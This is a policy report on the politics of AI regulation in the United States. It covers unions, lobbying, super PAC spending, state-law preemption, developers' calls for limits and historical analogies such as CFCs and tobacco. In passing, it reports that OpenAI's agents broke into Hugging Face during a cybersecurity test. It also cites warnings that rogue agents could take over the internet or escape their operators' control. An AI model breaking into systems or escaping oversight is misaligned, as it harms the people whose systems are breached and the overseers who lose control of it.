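Workers can oppose AI when their employers do not, and a union partly solves the problem Olson described because it already has dues, staff and members. American screenwriters won the best-known contract limiting AI after striking for nearly five months in 2023. Under the Writers Guild of America's agreement, studios may not treat AI as a writer or make writers use it, and must tell writers when material they are given came from AI. Video game performers struck for almost a year before their union, SAG-AFTRA, won a contract in July 2025 that requires companies to get performers' consent and pay them for digital replicas.

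Dockworkers on the American east coast won protection against fully automated equipment in early 2025, after their three-day strike the previous October closed ports from Maine to Texas. Call-centre workers have much less power, because an employer can route calls to another country or to a chatbot during a strike.

Unions with little power over employers can turn to legislators instead. The Communications Workers of America, which represents many call-centre workers, supports the Keep Call Centers in America Act. A Republican and a Democratic senator introduced the bill in July 2025. It would require companies to tell callers when they are talking to AI and, on request, transfer them to a person in the United States.

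Employers can block these laws as well as contracts. In 2023 and 2024, California's legislature passed bills, backed by the Teamsters union, to require a human driver in heavy self-driving trucks, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. In October 2025 he vetoed another union-backed bill, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Business groups had argued that the bill would burden companies using ordinary tools, much as the US Chamber later argued in New York.

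Licensed professions start from a stronger position, since the law already bars unlicensed people from doing their work. They only have to persuade legislators to extend that rule to software. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, with support from the state's association of social workers, but let licensed therapists use it for administrative tasks. Oregon stopped AI systems from calling themselves nurses. In California, doctors sponsored a 2024 law that prevents health insurers from denying treatment based on software alone.

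George Stigler argued that professions use regulation to keep out rivals, and the Illinois law does protect therapists' income. But a chatbot that mishandles a suicidal patient is also a real danger, so therapists resemble both the Baptists in Bruce Yandle's theory, who support a rule on moral grounds, and the bootleggers, who profit from it. These laws and contracts control how people use AI in particular jobs. Developers can still train more powerful models, though a ban that closed off a large market would make doing so slightly less profitable.

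Unions have also joined broader campaigns on AI policy. In a letter posted by the watchdog group Check My Ads, AFSCME (a large union of public employees), the American Federation of Teachers and the CWA joined many civil society groups in asking the Senate majority leader to reject the Great American AI Act. The CWA, the Service Employees International Union and an association of voice actors signed a statement on AI published by the Economic Policy Institute. The other signatories include consumer and civil rights groups but few, if any, large employers.

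### Whether politicians propose limits

Most politicians who discuss AI and work want to speed up AI's adoption. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) draws on about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The two political scientists searched for words related to AI and automation and found 19,411 speeches. An AI model then picked out 5,317 that dealt with AI's effects on work and recorded up to two policy responses in each. For 538 speeches that a person also read, the model's classification of relevance matched the person's 97.8 per cent of the time.

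| Response | Examples | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | Help for firms that adopt AI, infrastructure | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | Safeguards, worker consultation, moratoriums, robot taxes | 21.8% |
| Training | Reskilling, AI literacy | 20.6% |
| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, basic income | 2.3% |

Politicians therefore mentioned restriction about as often as training and compensation combined. The 21.8 per cent overstates support for slowing AI down, since it includes milder ideas such as consulting workers before a company installs new software. Chueri and Törnberg expected compensation to rank behind regulation, but it was nearly absent. They suggest that the people who lose from AI may not yet be numerous or settled enough to demand compensation.

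Parties disagreed first about whether AI was a threat. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view described AI as a threat to work, and the radical left was the only party group that mainly proposed restricting it. Greens split evenly between restricting and enabling it. Social democrats described AI as a threat about as often as an opportunity, but leaned towards enabling it.

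Conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right parties mostly saw AI as an opportunity. This is surprising for the radical right, because earlier research found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties. In the United States, Steve Bannon and other right-wing populists have attacked the AI industry, but radical-right parties in these parliaments have mostly not done so.

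Parties in government were also keener on AI than parties in opposition, even after Chueri and Törnberg controlled for ideology, country and year. A party that attacks AI in opposition may therefore soften once it has to run the economy. All the parties still rarely discuss the subject. Multiplying the study's figures for early 2026 suggests that AI and work came up in about 0.6 per cent of speeches.

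Speeches are weak evidence of how politicians will vote, and these are about jobs rather than dangers such as cyberattacks or weapons. The count also ends in April 2026, seven months before the American votes on data centres, so later debates could contain more calls for restriction.

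## AI developers that ask for rules and those that resist them

Few industries harmed by AI have asked Congress to limit it, but some AI developers have. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models, and in September 2026 the heads of several rival companies publicly agreed that development should slow down. Other parts of the AI industry have spent tens of millions of dollars to keep regulation light.

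### The industry and its lobbyists

The industry that benefits from AI includes more than the developers. Nvidia sells them chips, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz own stakes in AI companies. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a critical account by a group that wants stricter limits on political money, reports that investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each.

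Lobbying by the newer companies has grown quickly. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million, Microsoft about $5 million, Anthropic $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. These totals cover all of a company's lobbying, so the older companies' figures probably include a good deal unrelated to AI.

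Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counted 3,410 lobbyists working on AI and related issues such as self-driving cars in 2023, counting each person once per client. Technology companies had hired only about 20 per cent of them. The US Chamber of Commerce had 81, more than Microsoft's 60, and an insurers' association and General Motors had 30 each. Insurers and carmakers therefore already have people in Washington who know about AI issues, but they have mostly not used them to seek limits on developers.

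Some of the money in the 2026 elections was on the side of AI regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

### Two rival election funds

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the midterms. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. The larger network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*).

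Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded the other network, Public First, to support candidates who want stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million, complaining that "vast resources" had gone to the other side, according to Urwin's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) adds that Anthropic gave its money to an associated nonprofit on condition that it not be spent on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself. Meta set up its own super PACs to oppose strict rules in California and other states.

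AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Campaign Legal Center counted more than $180 million that AI companies and their executives gave to political groups, including money the groups had not spent.

Leading the Future follows the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 model of raising a large fund, rewarding allies in both parties and punishing opponents. Its main target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety and was running for Congress.

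| Race | Leading the Future's side | Public First's side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | $8.1m against Alex Bores | About $15m for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8m for Darline Graham (R) | – | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Flint lost |
| Florida 25th district | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
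| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

The South Carolina figure includes spending by a super PAC that promotes data centres. Graham's opponent used this support against her by calling her "Data Center Darline".

Neither network can claim that its money worked. In New York, Public First spent nearly twice as much as its rival, Leading the Future, and its candidate lost. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future's $8.1 million did not keep a supporter of regulation out of the seat. In November, most Republicans whom either network had backed in the closest races lost, while Democrats did well almost everywhere. Party probably mattered far more than AI money in those races. Baumgartner and colleagues similarly found that resources rarely decided who won a lobbying fight.

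Leading the Future also avoided the contests that could have tested its influence. By late October, only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Most of Leading the Future's later money went to safe seats, where spending cannot change the result but may earn a new member's goodwill. The network finished with just over $20 million unspent (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

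The fund could still discourage legislators in a way that election results do not show. State politicians now know that sponsoring an AI bill could bring $8 million of hostile advertising.

### The fight over state laws

After the Senate refused in July 2025 to block state AI laws, the White House tried to weaken them without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, the president told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

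Trade associations wanted much the same thing. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimated that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035. Its chief economist expected about $561 billion of this to come from extra tax revenue as AI was adopted faster, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 alone, which is better evidence that companies face many different rules. The association fought individual state bills too. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

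In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required large developers to undergo safety audits twice a year and disclose "catastrophic" risks. In return, it would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, praised the draft, while Public Citizen objected that states would lose the power to respond to harm.

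On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold meant to catch the most powerful models. The bill would bar states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline that reverses this part of the bill. Under "floor preemption", the federal rules become a minimum and more protective state laws stay in force. If the federal law required one audit a year and a state required two, for example, the July version would have blocked the state's second audit, and the revised one would allow it. Trahan has not released the full text.

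The revision came sixteen days after Democrats won a majority in the House, which may explain why she could offer the industry less. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new members take their seats in January, it will have to be reintroduced.

| Who | What they want from Washington |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation and one national rulebook |
| ITI | Preemption, limited liability for developers, voluntary safety standards |
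| White House | A "minimally burdensome" national standard |
| Anthropic | Compulsory testing and a government power to block dangerous models |
| Altman | A federal framework of safety standards |
| Trahan | Federal duties for the largest developers, with states free to go further |
| Public Citizen | No loss of state powers |

A federal minimum removes most of what ITI and CCIA hoped to gain, because companies would still face different rules in different states. Developers' responses to the FRONTIER Act may therefore reveal something about their motives. A developer that wanted a federal law mainly to escape state laws should lose interest in the Act, while one that wanted its rivals audited has as much reason to support it as before.

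### The calls of September 2026

In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing much faster than political institutions could respond. He wanted the law to require tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to let the government stop dangerous releases. In July he, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published a plan. All three wanted independent testing and an American-led body to oversee it, but they disagreed about the federal government's role (Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*).

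That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI threatened humanity.

On 12 September, Amodei warned in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that rogue AI agents might take over the internet in as little as six months. Three rivals endorsed the essay's general direction within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

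ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes Amodei's proposal that each leading developer give outside evaluators the sort of access employees have, including offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also proposed that the developers then agree, with help from democratic governments, on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".

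Amodei also set out three possible agreements with authoritarian governments, from easiest to hardest. The first would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. The second would require tests before a model's release, and the third would limit how fast AI systems could improve themselves. He accepted that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed.

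President Trump called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy", and the Speaker of the House largely deferred to him, while many Democrats wanted a stronger response (ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026)). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Altman had said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition law before working on safety. Outside evaluators can start work without either, but an agreement among rivals to slow down might be illegal without an exemption.

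### Whether any developer is in DuPont's position

DuPont supported limits on CFCs when strict American rules looked likely and it had substitutes to sell at better margins. No AI developer has a comparable substitute. DuPont's HFC-134a could not turn back into a CFC, but a safer AI model may retain dangerous abilities, because these are often the same ones that make it useful for finding software flaws or designing drugs.

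The closest equivalent would be a model that did the same work as its rivals but passed safety tests more reliably. If the law banned models that failed, its developer would win customers from the others. Anthropic presents itself as the safety-focused developer, so it might expect to benefit. But nobody seems to have tested whether its models would pass often enough, compared with its rivals' models, for the rule to earn Anthropic more than it cost.

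A developer could also gain because it had already paid for much of what the law required. Suppose, with invented figures, that evaluators and incident reports cost $50 million a year, and that one developer already spends $40 million on them voluntarily. The law would cost that developer an extra $10 million and an unprepared rival $50 million, giving the developer a $40 million advantage. This advantage is about a thousandth of the American AI market's 2025 revenue, which Campaign Legal Center puts at $41 billion. DuPont, by comparison, expected to charge several times as much for its substitutes as for CFCs.

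Fixed costs of this kind hurt small companies most, so critics often accuse large developers of using safety rules to keep out competitors. The FRONTIER Act's threshold weakens that objection, since a company that can afford to train such a large model can probably afford to have it audited.

A speed limit on AI development could benefit a developer much more than an audit rule would, but it is hard to say which developers would gain. The limit might preserve the leaders' position by stopping anyone from overtaking them. If it applied only to the most advanced models, though, companies behind the leaders could use the time to catch up.

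CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly all their revenue from AI, so a strict rule would also put more of their business at risk. Google and Meta could survive a strict limit more easily because they have large advertising businesses, yet Meta has paid for campaigns against state rules. A company's dependence on AI therefore does not predict which side it takes.

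AI developers resemble DuPont in wanting rules that also bind foreign competitors. Amodei makes this argument about China, though he is concerned about national security as well as trade.

### Concern or advantage

The best evidence that Anthropic's concern is sincere is that it asked for strict rules before they looked likely. In June, Amodei proposed a government power to block models, which could be used against Anthropic's own. His ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). DuPont and Philip Morris, by contrast, came to support regulation only after their executives had decided that some was coming. Anthropic has also made sacrifices for its position, including the gift to Public First, and has drawn attacks from a president whose government can do it a good deal of harm.

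However, a company can ask for a rule that is unlikely to pass without giving up much. It gains a reputation for responsibility and carries on as before, which was the point of Sacks's dare. Letting in outside evaluators is a real concession, but it does not by itself slow AI development.

The threat of regulation better explains the other developers' statements in September. The midterms were 51 days away, and some legislators were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown that was "not on its terms". The threat was less definite than the one DuPont faced, because Trump opposed new rules.

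OpenAI's record is especially mixed. Altman called for a slower pace and said the company would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Yet its president, Brockman, was among the largest donors to the network that wants light regulation. He gave the money personally, so this does not prove that OpenAI's public position was insincere, but a legislator would have reason to ask whether Altman or Brockman spoke for the company.

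A developer can also make the same proposal out of concern or for its own advantage. *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026) argues that large AI companies have no need to capture the rules because they are writing them. It is therefore worth examining what a proposal leaves out, whatever the motives behind it. Amodei's speed limit, for instance, would slow self-improving AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", so Anthropic could keep building more powerful models.

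### Research on regulatory capture

In regulatory capture, companies shape the rules they are supposed to obey, much as George Stigler described. Scholars worry about it in AI because officials depend on developers for technical knowledge. One version, information capture, happens when companies send a regulator so much complex material that others cannot compete for influence.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of information capture in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used an AI model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the results against comments they had labelled by hand. Businesses supplied less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran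 and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone allow information capture.

The count doesn't show which comments changed a rule. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. They also cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match a company's wishes even if the company hasn't captured anyone. The FRONTIER Act, for example, could match Anthropic's wishes simply because the bill's sponsors also wanted audits.

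Public comments also leave out private meetings, which financial firms dominated when regulators were writing the derivatives rules. In May 2026 a nonprofit linked to ITI flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with Google, Nvidia, Dell and others (Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*). Four days after the aides returned, Obernolte and Trahan published the first draft of their 269-page bill. A draft that long was presumably almost finished before the trip, so the trip probably changed little in it, but some of those aides work for the committee that will decide what happens to AI legislation.

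## How soon an opposing coalition could form, and which rules it would seek

Businesses first have to organise in support of a limit, and then legislators, regulators or courts have to impose one. In most of the historical cases, businesses took much longer to organise than officials took to impose the limit.

| Case | Public evidence of harm | Organised support for limits | Binding rule | Years for each part |
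|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1974, first scientific paper | 1986, the industry's alliance and DuPont | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 12, then 1 |
| Tobacco lawsuits | 1964, US Surgeon General's report | 1994, states and one insurer | 1998, national settlement | 30, then 4 |
| Tobacco law | 1964, the same report | 2000, Philip Morris | 2009, Tobacco Act | 36, then 9 |
| Debit card fees | No clear date | Mid-2000s, retailers | 2010, Durbin amendment | Unclear, then about 5 |
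| Climate, United States | 1988, testimony to the Senate | 2009, firms that would gain from the Waxman–Markey bill | None from Congress | 21, then 17 so far |

Several of these dates are debatable. If the CFC timeline starts with the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985, businesses organised within about sixteen months. The treaty took effect only on 1 January 1989, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Philip Morris was preparing for regulation before it said so publicly. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration* quotes a 1999 internal presentation that called it "desirable to work with regulators" on some questions.

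Governments can also adopt rules without organised business support. In 1988 Congress banned smoking on flights of two hours or less, over the tobacco industry's fierce opposition. It extended the ban to flights of up to six hours in 1989 and to all flights to and from the United States in 2000. Glantz and colleagues call this the one unequivocal public health success against tobacco in Congress.

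### What shortened and lengthened the wait

A crisis helped in two of the cases. The 2008 financial crash led to a bill that retailers could seek to amend, and the ozone hole ended a stalemate over CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe call the hole "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one". One campaigner warned in 1986 of an emergency that would make Chernobyl look minor.

Existing associations saved time too. The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy was formed to fight regulation, but six years later it announced its support for limits. DuPont also had experience working with regulators. Its chairman from 1974, the lawyer Irving Shapiro, thought that fighting every environmental law was counterproductive. In 1980 DuPont broke with its trade association to back a law that made companies pay to clean up abandoned waste sites.

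The states' lawsuits against cigarette makers took four years, less than half as long as the tobacco law, partly because a lawsuit does not need a majority in Congress. A ready substitute helped with CFCs. DuPont had published its research on alternatives in 1980, so it could tell governments in 1986 roughly how long replacing CFCs would take.

Scientific doubt, a friendly government and private workarounds all lengthened the wait, as did a weak early law. The 1965 Act that put health warnings on cigarette packs also blocked state and local controls on cigarette advertising, and Congress did not lift that block for 44 years. A federal AI law with modest duties and broad preemption could cause a similar delay. Voluntary promises might too, if legislators accept them as a reason to wait. Six AI companies signed a safety accord at the White House in the week of 1 October 2026, as Nolan (2026)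 reported in *AI's biggest players promise to police themselves at the White House*.

Maxwell and Briscoe predicted in 1997 that climate change would be harder to regulate than CFCs, because the costs of cutting emissions would fall on a few industries and the benefits would be widely spread. Limits on the most powerful AI models have the same problem, since a handful of developers would bear most of the cost.

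### How the AI sectors compare

Five conditions make a sector more likely to campaign for limits that reduce severe risks: its losses are visible and clearly due to AI, it already has an association, it has no easy private remedy, it depends little on AI suppliers, and the rules it wants would also make dangerous models safer. The ratings and time ranges below are judgments. "Strong" means the condition favours such a campaign, and the last column gives estimates of when one might begin.

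| Sector | Visible loss | Association | No private way out | Independence from suppliers | Effect on severe risks | Time to a campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Partial | Strong | Partial | Weak | Partial | 1–4 years |
| Rights holders | Partial | Strong | Weak | Partial | Weak | 1–5 years, with allies |
| AI deployers | Weak | Partial | Partial | Weak | Partial | 2–6 years |
| Insurers | Weak | Strong | Weak | Strong | Partial | 3–10 years |
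| Device makers and power users | Strong | Partial | Weak | Partial | Weak | 5 years or more, if at all |
| Outsourcing and software firms | Partial | Partial | Weak | Weak | Weak | 5 years or more, if at all |

**Banks** know what they spend on security but can rarely prove which model helped an attacker. They organise quickly. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which Jamie Dimon chairs, was new in May 2026 (Geller, 2026, *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*) and had nearly fifty member companies by late September.

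A bank cannot avoid being a target, but it can settle for early access to new models and better warnings. In July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and essential services would share information about security flaws, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Banks also rely heavily on AI. Almazora reports that JPMorgan has nearly 1,000 uses for AI and that more than 200,000 Bank of America employees work with AI tools. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among its members, and one of its aims is the "secure adoption" of language models.

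Banks are still likely to organize soonest, because they already resent the cost and the danger is growing. In July Dimon compared the release of Anthropic's Mythos to "giving ballistic missiles to individuals". A crippling attack could lead banks to campaign for rules within months.

**Rights holders** can often name the works a developer copied, but lost sales are harder to measure. Many associations represent them, and they can easily settle with developers by selling licences. Most can produce a book or a film without a developer's help, though some now earn fees from developers or depend on Google for readers. They already lobby hard on copyright, so the 1–5 years is a guess at how long their companies might take to back safety rules as part of a wider alliance.

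**AI deployers** mostly fear losses that have not happened yet, and their council has only seven members. They can switch suppliers or negotiate better contracts, but they still depend on someone else's model. They could reduce severe risks by pushing for better incident reports, or increase them by resisting sudden shutdowns. They will probably ask for information first and consider limits only after an expensive failure.

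**Insurers** depend little on AI developers and have long-established associations, but they can exclude AI from their policies. The incident data and safety standards that would help insurers could also reduce severe risks. The estimated time range is long because insurers have had few AI claims so far. One large loss on policies that still cover AI would shorten it.

**Device makers and power users** lose most clearly, through higher memory prices and electricity bills, but they can raise their own prices or ask for data centres to pay more. Cheaper memory and power would not make AI models safer. Axios' *AI Infrastructure Coalition launches to push pro-AI policies* (2025) describes a group that represents some of their suppliers, including chip manufacturers and energy providers, alongside AI developers. Some device makers also sell to the AI industry, while a supermarket with a high electricity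 bill does not.

**Outsourcing and software firms** can make up for lost business by reselling AI, so they would mostly want fair access to developers' models. They have organised as firms that build AI into their products, not as opponents. Salesforce, Atlassian, Box, Docusign and four other companies formed the AI Integrators Council in June 2025 to represent such firms, according to Axios (2025).

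### Which rules would reduce severe risks

Copyright payments would not stop a model from helping someone build a weapon or from escaping its operators' control. Liability, incident reporting and security requirements could protect both businesses and the public, depending on how they are written.

*Liability* would help deployers recover losses that standard contracts now leave with them. It would also give developers a reason to prevent failures, up to the amount they could pay. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has $100bn to lose and its model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1tn of damage. The expected damage is $1bn a year, but the developer's expected payment is only $100m. It would therefore refuse to spend $500m a year on a safeguard that removed the danger, even though the public would gain $1bn. Liability works best for harms that are expensive but not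 catastrophic, so the largest risks also need rules that apply before anything goes wrong.

*Incident reporting* has a similar gap. Deployers want to hear about faults in models they have bought. A duty to notify customers about faults in released products might not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during OpenAI's own test. To reduce severe risks, the duty would have to include near misses and incidents inside the developer, with reports going to a regulator that can act on them.

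*Security duties* bring the two aims closest together. Rules could require developers to protect their models from theft, test them for dangerous hacking abilities, and give essential services time to repair flaws before a release. Banks would gain directly from all three. But early access already solves much of the problem for a bank that receives it, and a small water company may not receive it. Almazora reports that attacks on water systems in Minnesota and other states have already added urgency to Dimon's effort. A rule that covered every essential service would protect far more people than private arrangements with the largest banks.

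### Allies outside business

Non-business groups could ask for the rules that companies leave out. In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, hosted about 90 people from unions, churches, parents' groups and political movements in New Orleans. In March it published the resulting 33 principles as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

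The declaration calls for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. It also calls for off-switches, independent oversight, legal liability for developers and protection of children from manipulative chatbots. It does not mention payment for copyrighted work.

Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, the parents' group Parents RISE! and Public Citizen. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed. By signing, the teachers' union endorsed limits on superintelligence, though on its own it might have asked only for safer chatbots in schools. Its president, Randi Weingarten, said the union acting alone could put only limited pressure on legislators, according to AIChief's *AI's Political Resistance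 Rises* (2026), a summary of an article in The Verge.

Safety groups need such allies because few voters put the groups' main concern first. In a poll for the Future of Life Institute, 69 per cent of likely voters wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. But respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements (*Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI*, 2026), which does not measure how much they cared. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported research by the Seismic Foundation, another AI safety group, which found that the public ranked existential risk below job losses and damage to relationships. Voters may accept a limit on superintelligence, but they are more likely to campaign about work or children.

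No large bank, insurer, publisher or film studio is among the organisations that signed the declaration. The organisers deliberately left out the AI industry because corporate interests tend to dominate such meetings. Harmed industries would probably like the principle that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm, since insurers and deployers need that information to settle claims. They would find it harder to accept the declaration's rule that deployers are liable as well as developers, and its demand for prompt shutdowns, which is close to the "kill switch" that worries the deployers' council.

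The groups outside business also disagree with each other. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that some people on the labour left find warnings about extinction alienating, while some safety advocates think opponents of data centres exaggerate how much water the centres use. In a North Carolina congressional primary in March 2026, a super PAC led by a safety advocate supported Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won, while Sanders endorsed her challenger, Nida Allam.

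### When one partner gets paid

An alliance may split once one partner has what it wants. A publisher might leave after a licence deal, a bank after early access to models, and a deployer after a promise of better incident reports. The partners who wanted limits on dangerous models would then have less money and fewer lobbyists.

The states' neglect of tobacco control after their settlement supports this objection. Demands for payment can also block a stronger rule. According to *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts*, the Senate defeated the stronger deal that preceded the 1998 settlement after the sums demanded grew too large for the industry to accept.

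Campaigners can agree to a bad deal even when nobody pays them. In 1970 health groups worked with tobacco companies to take cigarette advertisements off American television and radio. Broadcasters had been required to air free anti-smoking messages in reply to the advertisements, and that requirement ended when the advertisements did. Glantz and colleagues say the messages had influenced viewers more than the advertisements had, and the companies advertised elsewhere.

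SAG-AFTRA is a counterexample. It won limits on digital replicas from film studios in 2023, yet in 2024 it endorsed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, and in 2026 it signed the declaration. But the union's members still fear for their jobs, and its deal was with studios, not AI developers. A publisher that receives regular fees from OpenAI has more to lose by continuing to support regulation.

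Partners can reduce the risk by setting aside part of any payment for the common cause. The tobacco settlement funded the "truth" campaign against youth smoking, which continued even as the states underfunded their own programmes, according to *Cost-Effectiveness of Using Mass Media to Prevent Tobacco Use among Youth*. Governments can also limit how much a business ally gains. In 1990 Congress taxed some of the extra profit that DuPont and other producers would have made as CFCs became scarce.

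An alliance is harder to break up when every partner needs the same clause. In the 2025 Senate fight over state AI laws, deleting one provision satisfied both musicians and child-safety groups. A bill combining copyright payments with safety tests would be easier to split, because legislators could pass the payments and drop the tests.

### The pace of new models

Suppose banks began a campaign in 2027. In the historical cases that produced a rule, the rule came one to nine years after the campaign began. On that timeline, a binding rule would come between 2028 and 2036. If a leading developer released a major model every four months, it would release between three and 27 more in the meantime.

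Delay mattered less for the design of the CFC treaty than it would for an AI rule, because the chemicals on sale in 1987 were much the same as those in 1974. An AI rule written for the model that caused the first complaints may not cover what later models can do. Legislators can partly solve this by tying duties to what a model can do in tests and letting a regulator update the tests. They cannot undo all the effects of delay, since nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

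Some coalitions and laws on AI have formed faster than those on CFCs or tobacco did. The critical infrastructure alliance reached nearly fifty companies in under five months, and Tennessee protected musicians' voices less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. But the alliance has not secured a limit on developers, and Tennessee's law is narrow. A federal rule on dangerous models would face much richer opponents and, at present, a hostile president.

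A disaster could cut the wait to months, as thalidomide did for drug regulation, especially if banks, insurers and safety groups had already agreed on a bill.
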